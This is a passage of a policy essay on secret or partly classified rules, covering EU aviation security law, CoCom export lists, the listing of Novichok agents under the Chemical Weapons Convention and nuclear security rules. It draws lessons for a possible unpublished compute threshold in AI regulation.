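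The narrower remedy avoided a practical problem, because the annex presumably also contained security procedures that airports were using every day. A declaration of non-existence would have removed the legal basis for those procedures as well as for the list. But the narrower remedy was also a weaker deterrent, since the Commission had hidden the list from the public for more than five years and the only legal consequence was that it could not enforce the list against them.

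### The public part and the classified part

Before the judges ruled, EU lawmakers had agreed to divide aviation security law into a public part and a classified part. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008) dates from a month before Sharpston gave her opinion, though Heinrich's case had been pending since 2006 and may have influenced the drafters. In August 2008 the European Commission adopted new detailed rules, *measures for the implementation of the common basic standards on aviation security* (2008), and this time it published the list of prohibited articles.

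Under Article 18 of the 2008 regulation, the Commission must "as a general rule" publish measures that directly affect passengers. The Commission's reports on its airport inspections are classified, as are detailed measures that contain sensitive security information. A list of prohibited articles is one of the detailed measures, so on the wording alone the Commission could perhaps have argued that some entries were too sensitive to publish, but that argument would be very hard to win after *Heinrich*.

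The European Commission published the detailed rules now in force in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). The regulation's list of blunt instruments banned from the cabin includes baseball bats, clubs and martial arts equipment, but not tennis rackets. The sensitive measures are in a separate classified decision, C(2015) 8005, addressed to the member states.

The choice of a decision instead of a regulation matters because such decisions do not need to be published. Under the treaty rule that Sharpston (2008) quoted in *Gottfried Heinrich*, they take effect when the Commission notifies the people or governments they are addressed to. In another passage of her opinion, which the campaign group Papers, Please! reproduced in *European court invalidates secret carry-on baggage blacklist*, she wrote that the list of prohibited articles should be public, as should any other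 measure that did not objectively need to be secret. The Commission's current arrangement is close to what she recommended.

Readers of the public regulation can see roughly where the secrets are. It lists the ways airports may screen their staff, including hand searches, metal detectors and explosive detection dogs, and then refers to additional provisions in C(2015) 8005. Its rules on identity cards, vehicle checks and exemptions contain similar references. In Manes's terms the decision is a shallow secret, though the Commission could make it easier to find. The list of aviation security laws on the Commission's *Legislation* page does not include it.

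The public learns little when the classified decision changes. *Sikkerhet i sivil luftfart* (2025), on the Norwegian site Europalov, reproduced a Commission notice about an amendment that a committee of national officials was due to vote on in March 2025. The notice described the subject as "certain detailed measures". The Commission kept the draft out of its public register but made it available to the European Parliament and the Council, so elected politicians could check it.

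| Rule | Passengers | Airports and airlines | National authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles banned from the cabin | Can read it | Can read it | Can read it |
| Permitted methods of screening | Can read it | Can read it | Can read it |
| Sensitive screening measures | Cannot read it | Receive the parts they need to know | Can read it |

For passengers, this division follows Dan-Cohen's distinction between conduct rules and decision rules fairly closely. They can check the list to see what they may carry, while the hidden measures cover how staff search. A passenger who carries nothing on the list complies with the rules even without knowing those measures.

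For an airport, the unpublished measures are conduct rules that it must carry out. Commission inspectors can visit without warning, and member states must set penalties for failures. The national authority sends each operator, in writing, the parts it needs to know, so this is a system of confidential guidance. It seems to work, probably because airports have little reason to evade rules that protect their own passengers, whereas an AI company that received a secret threshold would often want to get as close to it as possible.

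### The scanner restriction of 2024

A recent dispute over scanners shows what airports and passengers lose under this arrangement. Passengers may normally take liquids through security only in containers of up to 100 millilitres. In the years before 2024, some airports bought scanners that make 3D images of bags, and EU rules allowed those airports to accept larger bottles.

On 31 July 2024 the Commission announced that airports with these scanners would have to go back to the 100-millilitre limit from 1 September. It said the change was a precaution to address a temporary technical issue, not a response to a new threat. ACI Europe, the airports' trade association, complained that the restriction penalised the airports that invested early in better equipment. In July 2025 the Commission allowed larger containers again for one model, made by Smiths Detection, after it passed further tests.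 Other models remained restricted, so the limit a passenger faced depended on which scanners the airport used.

Unlike the 2003 annex, this was not secret law, because passengers always knew how much liquid they could carry. But they could not check the reason for the restriction. The Commission did not explain publicly what the scanners had missed or how often. The public regulation sorts scanners into named standards, but the detailed performance requirements are in C(2015) 8005. An outside engineer could not judge whether the fault was serious or whether it justified restricting every model. Airports could ask their national authority for more information, but they could not use classified test results to argue their case publicly.

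The Commission had a strong reason for its silence about the fault, because an attacker might have learned from a description of it which liquid to put in which bottle. But passengers had to know the new limit to obey it, and anyone who read it could infer that the scanners had trouble with large containers of liquid. Laboratories could draw similar conclusions from a sudden cut in an AI compute limit.

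### An AI ban with an unpublished annex

Suppose the EU adopts a regulation that bans training dangerous AI systems and puts the compute threshold in an unpublished annex. The Commission then orders a company to stop a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company could argue under *Heinrich* that the annex does not bind it, and would very probably win. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by publishing its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

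Such a ruling would make the threshold unenforceable against reckless and careful companies alike. The Commission would have to rely on the public part of the law, as France suggested Austria could do in Heinrich's case. That might succeed if the public part had a clear catch-all clause. If it banned only "dangerous AI", a reckless company would argue that nobody could know what the words meant.

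The Commission could not solve this by sending the annex to the 27 governments and telling each to pass its own ban, because the judges in *Heinrich* required both the national measure and the EU regulation behind it to be public. They left open whether the duty to publish regulations has any exceptions, but said that rules like the changes to the list must "in any event" be published if they impose obligations on individuals. Any exception for national security would more likely cover rules that bind only officials.

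### Duties on governments

A classified decision that bound only governments, for example by specifying which data centres they must inspect first, would have a much better chance. The Commission already does something similar for airports.

But *Heinrich* gives only limited support for this. The duties that governments still had after the judgment came from the public regulation of 2002, so the judges did not have to decide whether the secret annex could bind a government. A decision addressed to the member states avoids that question because the treaty lets it take effect once they are notified of it.

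A licensing law would be a harder case. The EU could publish a rule that nobody may train a model above 10²³ operations without permission, and secretly instruct governments to refuse permission above 10²⁴. Developers would know when they had to apply, so the public rule would give fair warning of the offence. But the secret instruction would determine what they were allowed to build. A court might treat it as guidance for officials or as a hidden limit on developers, and *Heinrich* doesn't settle which.

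### Companies that have been told

The Commission might instead give the threshold privately to every large AI company. Heinrich had no access to the annex, so his case does not show whether an unpublished rule binds someone who has read it. Two later cases about cigarettes come closer to answering that question.

An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit. The limits are public, but the directive requires laboratories to measure emissions using International Organization for Standardization (ISO) methods that the EU had not printed in the *Official Journal*. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that the ISO method gives readings that are too low, because it does not account for smokers covering part of the filter when they hold a cigarette. According to Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist*,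 a Dutch public health institute found that more intense testing could put virtually all filter cigarettes on the Dutch market over the limits. People who cannot see the test method may therefore be unable to tell what a public limit allows.

In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the European Court of Justice upheld the directive and explained that the ISO methods bound tobacco companies, which could get the official text through national standards bodies, but did not bind the general public. This is the best argument in EU law for confidential guidance. If access to a rule is enough to bind a company, the Commission could give an AI threshold to the five or ten companies able to reach it and then enforce it against them.

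The second judgment, in April 2026, both supports and weakens that argument. The foundation had by then seen the ISO methods, and the judges held that it could no longer demand a different test merely because those methods were unpublished. So knowledge of an unpublished rule can count against someone outside the industry too. But the judges also required the EU to make the methods available to people like the foundation and to bear the cost. A classified threshold could not meet the standard in the European Court of Justice's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), which requires access to be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory".

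The obstacle to free access in the cigarette cases was that the standards can be protected by intellectual property rights; nobody wanted to keep the methods secret for security reasons. The judges might allow more secrecy for a threshold that pointed to dangerous AI techniques, or they might decide that a group campaigning for AI safety has as good a claim to check compliance as a group campaigning against smoking. Neither court judgment is a safe basis for predicting which they would do.

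The Commission could also send each company its own formal decision, much like the American letters to Nvidia. The treaty allows such a decision to take effect when the company receives it. But if twenty companies received identical decisions, one of them could argue that the Commission had really made a general rule and should have published it. A start-up that received no decision would not be bound, though it might be the company that most needed to know the limit.

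## Withheld control lists: the Cold War embargo and Novichok nerve agents

In January 1950 the United States and its allies began a joint embargo on selling strategic goods to communist countries. For more than four years, the British government withheld from exporters the list of goods it would not let them sell to the Soviet Union. Ministers eventually published the list because traders needed it. In the 1990s Western governments kept a class of nerve agents off a public treaty list, partly because they feared that naming the agents would help others make them. A list of banned AI research would face both difficulties, because researchers would need to read it and publishing it might help someone do the banned research.

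### CoCom's lists

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the embargo from Paris. Its members came to include Japan and most of NATO. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that CoCom had no treaty behind it and no enforcement power. Its members decided unanimously what to restrict, and each government applied the decisions through its own export law.

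CoCom's restrictions covered weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. The committee sorted the industrial goods into three lists. Members agreed not to sell anything on International List I unless the committee made an exception. They could sell limited quantities of goods on List II. They could sell goods on List III freely, but had to track how the buyer used them and report the sale to the committee.

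The CIA's *List of Export Control Lists (U.S., U.K. and International)* (1956), compiled by American trade officials, records how governments classified these lists and the national lists based on them.

| Document | Date | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom's first embargo list | November 1949 | Secret |
| CoCom's lists, fourth edition | August 1954 | Secret |
| British list matching International Lists I and II | October 1954 | Unclassified |
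| American comparison of the international and US lists | November 1954 | Secret |
| British amendments matching CoCom's amendments | August 1955 | Unclassified |
| CoCom's lists, fifth edition | December 1955 | Confidential |

From October 1954, anyone, including a Soviet trade official, could read in the *Board of Trade Journal* which goods Britain had banned or limited. The international lists covering the same goods stayed secret. The inventory includes no published British equivalent of List III, which then covered about 60 items. List III was mostly a decision rule in Dan-Cohen's sense, because it was guidance for officials on which sales to watch, and an exporter could obey the law without reading it.

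By 1979 outsiders could also reconstruct CoCom's industrial list from American publications. The US government published its own, longer list and marked the items that its allies controlled too, so a reader only had to remove the unmarked items.

### Why Britain published its list

In May 1952 a member of Parliament asked for the full list of goods that Britain would not sell to the Soviet Union. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister responsible for trade, replied that publication "would not be in the public interest", according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 01 May 1952 vol 499 cc1657-8*, 1952). He said that the Soviet list was much more complicated than the one for China, which the government had published in 1951, but did not explain why a complicated list had to be secret. The Chinese list was longer, with about 480 items against 250 on the Soviet list, according to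 Hansard for 25 February 1954.

The British government did regularly publish an order listing everything that needed an export licence, for strategic or other reasons. Manufacturers could tell from it that they had to apply, but not whether officials would refuse. AI developers would be in the same position under a public licensing rule with secret grounds for refusal.

By July 1954, one member of Parliament claimed, the Board of Trade was holding up nearly £27 million of Russian orders for machine tools. Another complained that British companies lost orders by submitting their specifications to the authorities, while German competitors won them by not asking. Thorneycroft said he had no evidence of this, but if it was true, companies were losing business because they tried to obey the embargo. Secrecy was not the only cause of the delays, since Thorneycroft was also renegotiating the list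 with the Americans.

Thorneycroft wanted a shorter list and stricter enforcement, and he told Parliament that some form of publication would probably be "bound up with" enforcing it well (Hansard, 13 July 1954). Two weeks later he announced that CoCom had agreed to cut the embargo list from about 250 items to 170 and the list of limited goods from 90 to 20. Until he could publish the details, any exporter could ask his department for confidential guidance on a particular product (Hansard, 26 July 1954).

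After the list came out in October, Thorneycroft said that "everybody should know where they are". Ian Mikardo, a Labour member, answered that many products fit none of the entries on even a careful list, so companies would still have to ask. Hansard for 28 October 1954 suggests that the new system was nonetheless faster. Officials had by then granted 116 of the 150 applications to sell machine tools to the Soviet Union that were waiting in July. Thorneycroft also said that Britain was now free to sell three-quarters of the goods on a shopping list from the Soviet trade minister.

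### What the minister refused to publish in 1958

In March 1958 Arthur Lewis, another Labour member, asked Thorneycroft's successor, David Eccles, for a list of the strategic goods he intended to propose to the committee in Paris, and for the reasons why they were strategic. Eccles replied, "No. Such lists are always confidential" (Hansard, 27 March 1958). His refusal does not show that Britain had gone back to hiding the embargo, because two months earlier he had told Parliament exactly where to find the list in force and sent copies to the member who asked for it (Hansard, 28 January 1958).

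British ministers therefore published the rule and kept the proposals and the reasoning secret. Eccles did not say why, but some explanations are obvious. If a Soviet buyer had learned that Britain wanted to ban a machine, he could have ordered several before the ban began. He might also have learned from the reasoning what Western analysts thought the Soviet armed forces lacked. Keeping the proposals and reasoning secret while publishing the rule is close to Rudesill's distinction between secret law and secret fact, and it fits the ordinary claim that officials need privacy to deliberate.

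The international lists referred to these negotiations. In the CIA's *International China Embargo List* (1953), a secret CoCom document, one column cites the committee papers in which members had agreed each item's definition. Exporters did not need that column, and a government could leave it out of a national list without hiding any part of the rule.

### What secrecy achieved

The secrecy may have protected CoCom's members from their own voters more than from the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a suggestion that publicity might have forced some members to leave because of political pressure at home or conflicts with their own laws. In May 1951 the American government also planned to keep publicity to a minimum, especially overseas, and to publish the details of List I only as a last resort, according to a note to the State Department's circular telegram *460.509/5–1251*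 (1951).

CoCom lasted until 1994, but it is hard to know how much secrecy contributed, because the members also had a strong financial reason to cooperate at the start. In 1949 Western Europe received about $6.3 billion in American aid, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe.

Hiding the list from the Soviet Union was much less likely to work, because Soviet buyers learned something about the limits each time a Western company failed to get a licence. From 1954 they could read the limits in a journal instead of placing orders to find them, which must have saved them some trouble. There is no good public evidence on whether they then ordered goods designed to fall just below the limits.

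A published list also didn't show exactly what CoCom would allow. The committee met every week to consider exceptions for particular sales, and the value of the sales it approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. About half the requests came from the United States, which had the strictest list. The American chip controls leave exporters with much the same uncertainty.

The most famous breach of the embargo happened when the limits were public. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union eight computer-guided machines for milling ship propellers (Wikipedia, *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*). Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. A company needs to know roughly what the limit is to tell a lie like that, but the officials could have uncovered the lie by inspecting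 the machines.

The members of an AI treaty could follow CoCom's example by classifying the shared record of their arguments and publishing the compute limit in each country's own law. But a classified annex that contained only the compute limit would protect nothing, because the limit would already be public.

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear equipment met privately in London. In 1977 they agreed guidelines on what to sell and on what conditions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency published them at the exporters' request months later, in 1978. Buyers could then read the conditions, though they had had no say in them. By 1992 British officials were worried that too few people would notice a new set of guidelines and planned to arrange a question in Parliament to publicise it, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 5-6 from FCO 177-695* (2023).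 But the agreements under which the agency inspects nuclear sites still have confidential parts.

### A chemical ban with a catch-all clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and now has 193 members, bans chemical weapons without relying on a list of them. Under Article II, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A factory may use a poisonous gas to make plastics even though nobody may load the same gas into a shell. Diplomats call this clause the general-purpose criterion.

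The treaty also has three public lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or weapon ingredients. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that also have some peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses on a large scale. The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may routinely examine. A country that makes a Schedule 1 chemical must describe the site to the OPCW, forecast its work each year and let inspectors in. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of such chemicals a year for research or medicine is exempt.

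Using an unscheduled chemical as a weapon is just as illegal as using a scheduled one, but no country has to declare it under the rules for scheduled chemicals. The schedules are therefore more like the margin in an AI prohibition, the point at which inspectors arrive, than the operative threshold.

An AI law could combine a broad ban with a published list for inspectors, but its catch-all clause would have to cover what a system can do and what its developer knows about it. The chemical ban depends on purpose, and hardly anyone makes a nerve agent by accident. But a company that trains a dangerous AI system will usually intend to make money, so a clause based only on intent would miss it.

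### Why governments left Novichok agents off the schedules

Novichok agents are nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed from the 1970s under a programme called Foliant, although Russia denies that it ever made them. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. In *Updating the CWC*, Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) give two reasons why those governments did not propose adding them to Schedule 1. Proposing to list a secret Soviet weapon would have revealed that a government knew about it, and Moscow might have found out how. Listing the agents publicly might also have encouraged other countries to make them.

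Koblentz mentions a third reason in Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*. Officials feared that listing the agents would force them to regulate the ingredients, which would burden the chemical industry and give enemies a clue to the recipe. The American government classified the agents as top secret for years.

The programme's existence was already public when countries began to sign the treaty. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist who had worked in it, and another scientist, Lev Fedorov, described it in the newspaper *Moscow News*. IDSA (2018), an Indian research institute, gives the article's title as "A Poisoned Policy". But Mirzayanov did not publish the agents' structures until his memoir, *State Secrets*, which Costanzi and Koblentz date to 2009.

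The case for silence was weaker after 2009, but it had not disappeared. Kelle, who was an OPCW official during the events he describes, examined what other scientists could learn from the open literature before 2018 in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). Published accounts disagreed about which chemicals were Novichok agents, and none gave evidence that a reader could check. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 and could not confirm any of the claims. An official listing would have shown which of the rumours governments believed, creating what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

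Doctors and police also lacked this information. Kelle found no verifiable published data on how to treat a victim, what protective equipment to wear or how to detect the agents.

### What the omission cost

The treaty took effect in 1997, and for the next 23 years no member had to declare Novichok agents as Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors had no routine reason to ask about them, and the OPCW's database for identifying chemicals had no reference data for them.

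It is less clear that an earlier listing would have caught anyone. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of failing for many years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s, which the catch-all clause already required it to declare. A government willing to break that rule would probably have hidden listed chemicals too, while honest members with small defensive research programmes would have filed extra forms. Any member could already have demanded a special inspection of a suspicious site in Russia, because such inspections are not limited to scheduled chemicals.

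The omission seems to have made Russia's denials easier. In an April 2018 paper to the OPCW, Russia said that nobody had asked about undeclared stocks during visits to its facilities in the early 1990s, and that the questions began only after Mirzayanov moved to the United States. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact part 1* disputes the suggestion that other countries were satisfied, pointing out that Western governments repeatedly raised concerns about Russian chemical weapons. But those governments had made no public claim about these particular agents in the treaty negotiations, so they had no such record to cite later.

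Late listing also let a country avoid declaring a site by dismantling it before the change took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok agents originated. Its official explanation was that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons.

### Listing whole families

On 4 March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. In June a local man, Charlie Rowley, found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died. Britain blamed Russian intelligence officers. Although the agent was not on the schedules, laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed its identity within weeks of the Salisbury attack.

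The attack removed much of the reason for staying silent about Novichok agents. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of them to Schedule 1. A family includes every chemical with certain features, and Kelle calculates that this approach covers about 300 billion possible molecules, even with some variants left out. Russia objected that some of the molecules covered might not be very toxic.

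In November Russia submitted five proposals of its own, with much narrower definitions of the Novichok agents. One of the five concerned an unrelated class of chemicals that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. The OPCW did not publish the proposals, but they became public when the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip controls, asked American companies how the changes would affect their business. As with CoCom's lists, officials had to disclose the details to those who would have to follow the rule.

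The OPCW's governing council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian package in February, mainly because OPCW staff thought that one of its five groups did not belong on Schedule 1. McLeish recounts in *Use of novichok agents* that in April Russia blocked the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package. Both proposals therefore went to the annual meeting of all members. Russia dropped the disputed group in September, and on 27 November the members adopted the rest of both proposals by consensus. This first change to the treaty's schedules took effect on 7 June 2020.

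Listing a family of chemicals instead of a single one can reduce an information hazard. A poisoner who sees one chemical on an official list learns that experts consider it worth banning, but if the entry covers billions of chemicals, most of which nobody has ever made, he learns only the general area to search. Listing a family would have helped less in 1993, when the general area was itself secret, but by 2019 it was public because Mirzayanov's book had been on sale for a decade.

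A broad definition also makes it harder to design a chemical that falls just outside it, because changing a small part of a molecule usually leaves it within the family. But the definition also covers harmless chemicals, and some people cannot tell what it includes. Kelle points out that a chemist can usually compare a molecule with the definition, but officials without training in chemistry need a list of names or software.

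The broad research categories in MIRI's draft treaty are roughly similar to these chemical families. But algorithms have no equivalent of a molecular structure that would let an expert quickly decide whether a new one belongs to a category, so an AI agency would still have to rule on methods one by one.

### The agent used on Navalny

The new schedules contained two broad Novichok families and one entry for a single agent. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that the single-agent entry left loopholes and recommended listing that agent's whole family. On 20 August, less than eleven weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW tested samples at Germany's request and found an unscheduled Novichok-type nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither.

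There is no direct evidence that the poisoners read the list and chose a chemical just outside it, although the timing fits. They would have gained little by doing so, because the catch-all clause made the attack illegal whatever chemical they used, and they would not have declared a listed chemical anyway. The agent might also have been made years before the new schedules.

A longer list would not have solved the larger problem of finding out what happened in Russia. The OPCW had a team ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally put questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. The 45 members could have asked for a special inspection, but as far as Kelle could tell in 2022, they had decided not to.

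### Whether publication increased the danger

There is no well-documented case of anyone making a Novichok agent from the published schedules. The agent used in Salisbury predated the listing, and the one used to poison Navalny wasn't on the list. According to Britain, the Salisbury attackers worked for a state that had inherited the weapons, so keeping the agents off the schedules could not have stopped them.

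This is weak evidence that listing was safe. A government that started a programme after reading the schedules would hide it, and a criminal who tried and failed would probably say nothing. Only a few years have passed since the change. A group of exporting countries also disclosed ingredients for the agents by adding them to its own public control list, a consequence of the listing that Koblentz says officials had feared.

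The 2019 decision is also a poor guide to what would have happened in 1993. By then, a scientist from the programme had published his account and an attack had made the agents famous, so official confirmation added little. In 1993, a foreign weapons laboratory might have learned from such confirmation that a new class of nerve agents existed and was worth developing, so Western governments' caution seems reasonable for that period. That caution is much harder to justify after 2009, when secrecy mostly kept inspectors and doctors from preparing for a weapon that its owners already understood.

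Publication did have benefits. Kelle cites more than a dozen later works on the agents, including advice for emergency nurses, a test for exposure and research on decontamination. Some appeared before the members voted, so the Salisbury attack probably did more than the listing to prompt this research. A few kinds of research, such as toxicity estimates for different agents, could help an attacker as well as a doctor.

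Most of the evidence that would settle the question is classified. Western intelligence agencies may know whether other countries tried to copy the Soviet work after 1992, after Mirzayanov's memoir or after the vote in 2019, and whether an earlier listing would have endangered a source. Costanzi and Koblentz say that in 2020 the OPCW had still not released its scientific advisers' report on the new agents. It is also unclear how many countries had to declare anything once the agents were on Schedule 1.

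## Nuclear rules with secret parts

A government can hide part of a rule from the public and still show it to the people who have to obey it. Countries that accept international nuclear inspections know the confidential terms, and so do the companies that run American power plants. But the United States also treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, and private citizens cannot find out exactly which information that covers. Comparing these rules is a way to test whether secrecy is easier to defend when everyone who must obey a rule knows its terms than when people can break it without knowing them.

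| Rule | Who must obey it | What is public | Who knows the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| International safeguards | Countries under inspection | The agreements and the quantities inspectors try to detect | The inspected country and the inspectors |
| American plant security | Power companies | A general description of the attack to prepare for | Officials and approved company staff |
| American nuclear secrecy | Everyone | The subjects covered and many topics that are no longer secret | Officials and contractors with clearance |

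### What an inspected country knows

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Their agreements with the agency are public, and so are the "significant quantities" that inspectors try to detect, such as eight kilograms of plutonium.

A significant quantity of plutonium, eight kilograms, is a decision rule that guides inspectors on how closely to look. It is not an operative threshold, because a country that diverted one kilogram to a weapons programme would also break its agreement. Because the figure is public, outsiders can dispute it. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the agency's quantities were much too high, but the agency did not change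 them.

The detailed terms for each site are confidential. They cover where operators measure their material, what records they keep and how often inspectors come. The agency has to protect industrial secrets, and a thief could use a description of where a plant keeps its plutonium.

The inspected country has to know these terms because its own operators do much of the work. They measure the material and keep the accounts, which inspectors then check. The basic calculation is:

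Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200, ships out 150 and finds 548 at the end. That leaves 2 kilograms missing (500 + 200 − 150 − 548 = 2). Small measurement errors could explain the gap, but inspectors and operators can only settle whether they do if they have agreed where and how to measure. If the agency used a secret method, the operator could not check or explain the result. The agency can still make some inspections without notice.

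These terms sometimes become public when the two sides disagree. In 2003 Iran agreed to tell the agency about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. Four years later it announced that it would return to an older version of the rule, which required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency replied that Iran could not change the terms on its own, and it described both versions in its reports. So when Iran's enrichment plant near Qom was revealed in 2009, other governments knew enough to argue about whether Iran had reported it too late.

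### Confidential documents and the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran and six world powers published an agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On the same day, Iran and the IAEA signed a public plan for settling questions about Iran's suspected past work on weapons. The plan mentioned two separate confidential arrangements, including one about the Parchin military site.

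Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, said they had learned of the arrangements from agency officials in Vienna. A law passed that May required the president to give Congress the agreement and all related documents, and they wanted the arrangements included. The Obama administration said that it did not have them and that the agency normally keeps such terms confidential. The administration briefed members of Congress in closed sessions instead.

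In August the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the Parchin arrangement, under which Iranians would take samples at the site themselves. Critics said Iran would be inspecting itself. Yukiya Amano, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called this a misrepresentation and said the arrangement was technically sound. He also said he was legally obliged to keep it confidential, as with hundreds of similar arrangements. In September Iranian staff took samples while the agency monitored the process.

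The secrecy was not unfair to Iran or the inspectors, who knew the terms. But Congress had to decide whether to oppose an agreement without being able to read how the agency would investigate Iran's past. Disclosing a rule only to those bound by it does not help outsiders who need to judge whether the rule is any good.

A later dispute concerned the agreement's published limit of 300 kilograms on Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported that the commission overseeing the agreement had privately exempted some material from the count. American officials denied that they had loosened the limit, and that December the parties had the IAEA publish the commission's decisions. An AI treaty could face a similar dispute if it published a limit of 10²⁴ operations but not its rulings on which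 operations count toward that limit.

### The attack a power plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires power companies to protect their reactors against an attack of a certain strength, which it calls the design basis threat. *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009) traces the rule to 1977, when it covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and perhaps inside information. In 1994 the commission added vehicle bombs, after an intruder got into a nuclear plant and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center.

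After the attacks of September 2001, the commission issued secret orders requiring companies to improve their security. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says that it and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian group, sued the commission for changing the rule without the public procedure that the law required. The case ended when the commission agreed to follow that procedure.

The resulting rule, from March 2007, describes the attackers in general terms. They may come in several groups through several entrances, be willing to die, use boats and bombs, or attack computers. The rule does not specify the number of attackers or the size of their bombs. Company staff may see those details if they have passed a background check and need them for their work.

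The details are secret because terrorists who knew how many attackers a plant was prepared for could bring more. The commission can safely share the number with the company, which would not misuse it. A company that builds its defences exactly to the hidden standard has done what the commission wanted. Plant security, like the airports' secret screening rules, is therefore a poor model for a secret compute threshold, because AI companies would want to get close to the threshold. It would be a better model for a rule on how strong an attempted theft an AI laboratory must be able to resist.

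The secrecy makes it hard for people who live near a plant to judge whether the standard is high enough. Companies have an interest in a low standard because they pay for the guards. They can also comment on details that their neighbours never see. In 2006 congressional auditors with access to the details reported that the commission's staff had dropped some proposed threats after hearing from the industry. The auditors said this gave the impression that the commission had considered what companies thought they could reasonably defend against instead of what terrorists might do.

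The commission also stages mock attacks on plants and publishes summaries of the results. The summaries give the public some evidence about whether the guards can meet the standard, but they do not show whether the standard is too low.

### A challenge to the secret studies

The 2007 rule left out attacks from the air. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, had asked the commission to prepare for attackers as strong as those of September 2001 and to make companies build shields of steel beams and cables around their reactors. The commission refused, saying that the rule covered only threats that private guards could reasonably defend against and that protecting the skies was the federal government's job. The commission expected existing safety measures to limit the damage if a plane got through.

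Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the rule. In July 2009 a federal appeals court ruled against them two to one. Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall wrote that guards could fight intruders but, without anti-aircraft weapons, could do little about an airliner.

The challengers also argued that the commission should not have relied on information the public couldn't see. All three judges rejected this argument because the Atomic Energy Act specifically allows the commission to withhold security information about nuclear plants.

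Judge Sidney Thomas nevertheless thought the commission had not justified leaving out aircraft. Every study in the public record, including some the commission had paid for, found that a crash might do serious harm. The commission said that newer, unpublished studies of particular plants showed the danger was low, but it did not discuss the older ones. Thomas complained in a footnote that the judges had to take the secret studies "on faith", because the commission had not offered to let them read even a censored version in private.

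The judges in the *Gilmore* case had at least read the secret airport directive before they ruled on it. The commission could have given Hall and Thomas the same chance without telling the public anything. Instead, the court accepted an assurance, which no outsider had checked.

The challengers could sue only because the commission had said publicly that the rule did not cover aircraft. If it had kept the whole list of threats secret, New York would not have known what to object to. Publishing the category while keeping the numbers secret let the public argue about the most important gap, though terrorists could read about it too.

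In a 2006 case about a Californian reactor, the same court had already held that security concerns did not exempt the commission from environmental law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Review of Terrorist Threat to Reactor Ordered*, Thomas accepted that the public might have no right to read the commission's analysis of terrorist threats. An agency may therefore have to do an analysis even if it need not publish it.

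### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and using them to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) includes a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian. He found that officials applied the category even to ideas that arose "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

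The first version of the 1946 bill would have let scientists share basic research freely and restricted only technical methods. After news of Soviet spying broke early that year, senators gave up on separating the two and restricted both. Officials drawing up a list of banned AI research would also have difficulty separating them, since a mathematical result about learning can quickly become a training method.

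The subjects the Act covers are public, but parts of the guides that officials use to apply it are classified. A guide that listed exactly which facts were secret would give some of them away. The Energy Department publishes a long list of topics it has declassified. A physicist can therefore find out which subjects are sensitive and which facts are safe to discuss, but not always whether a new idea is classified.

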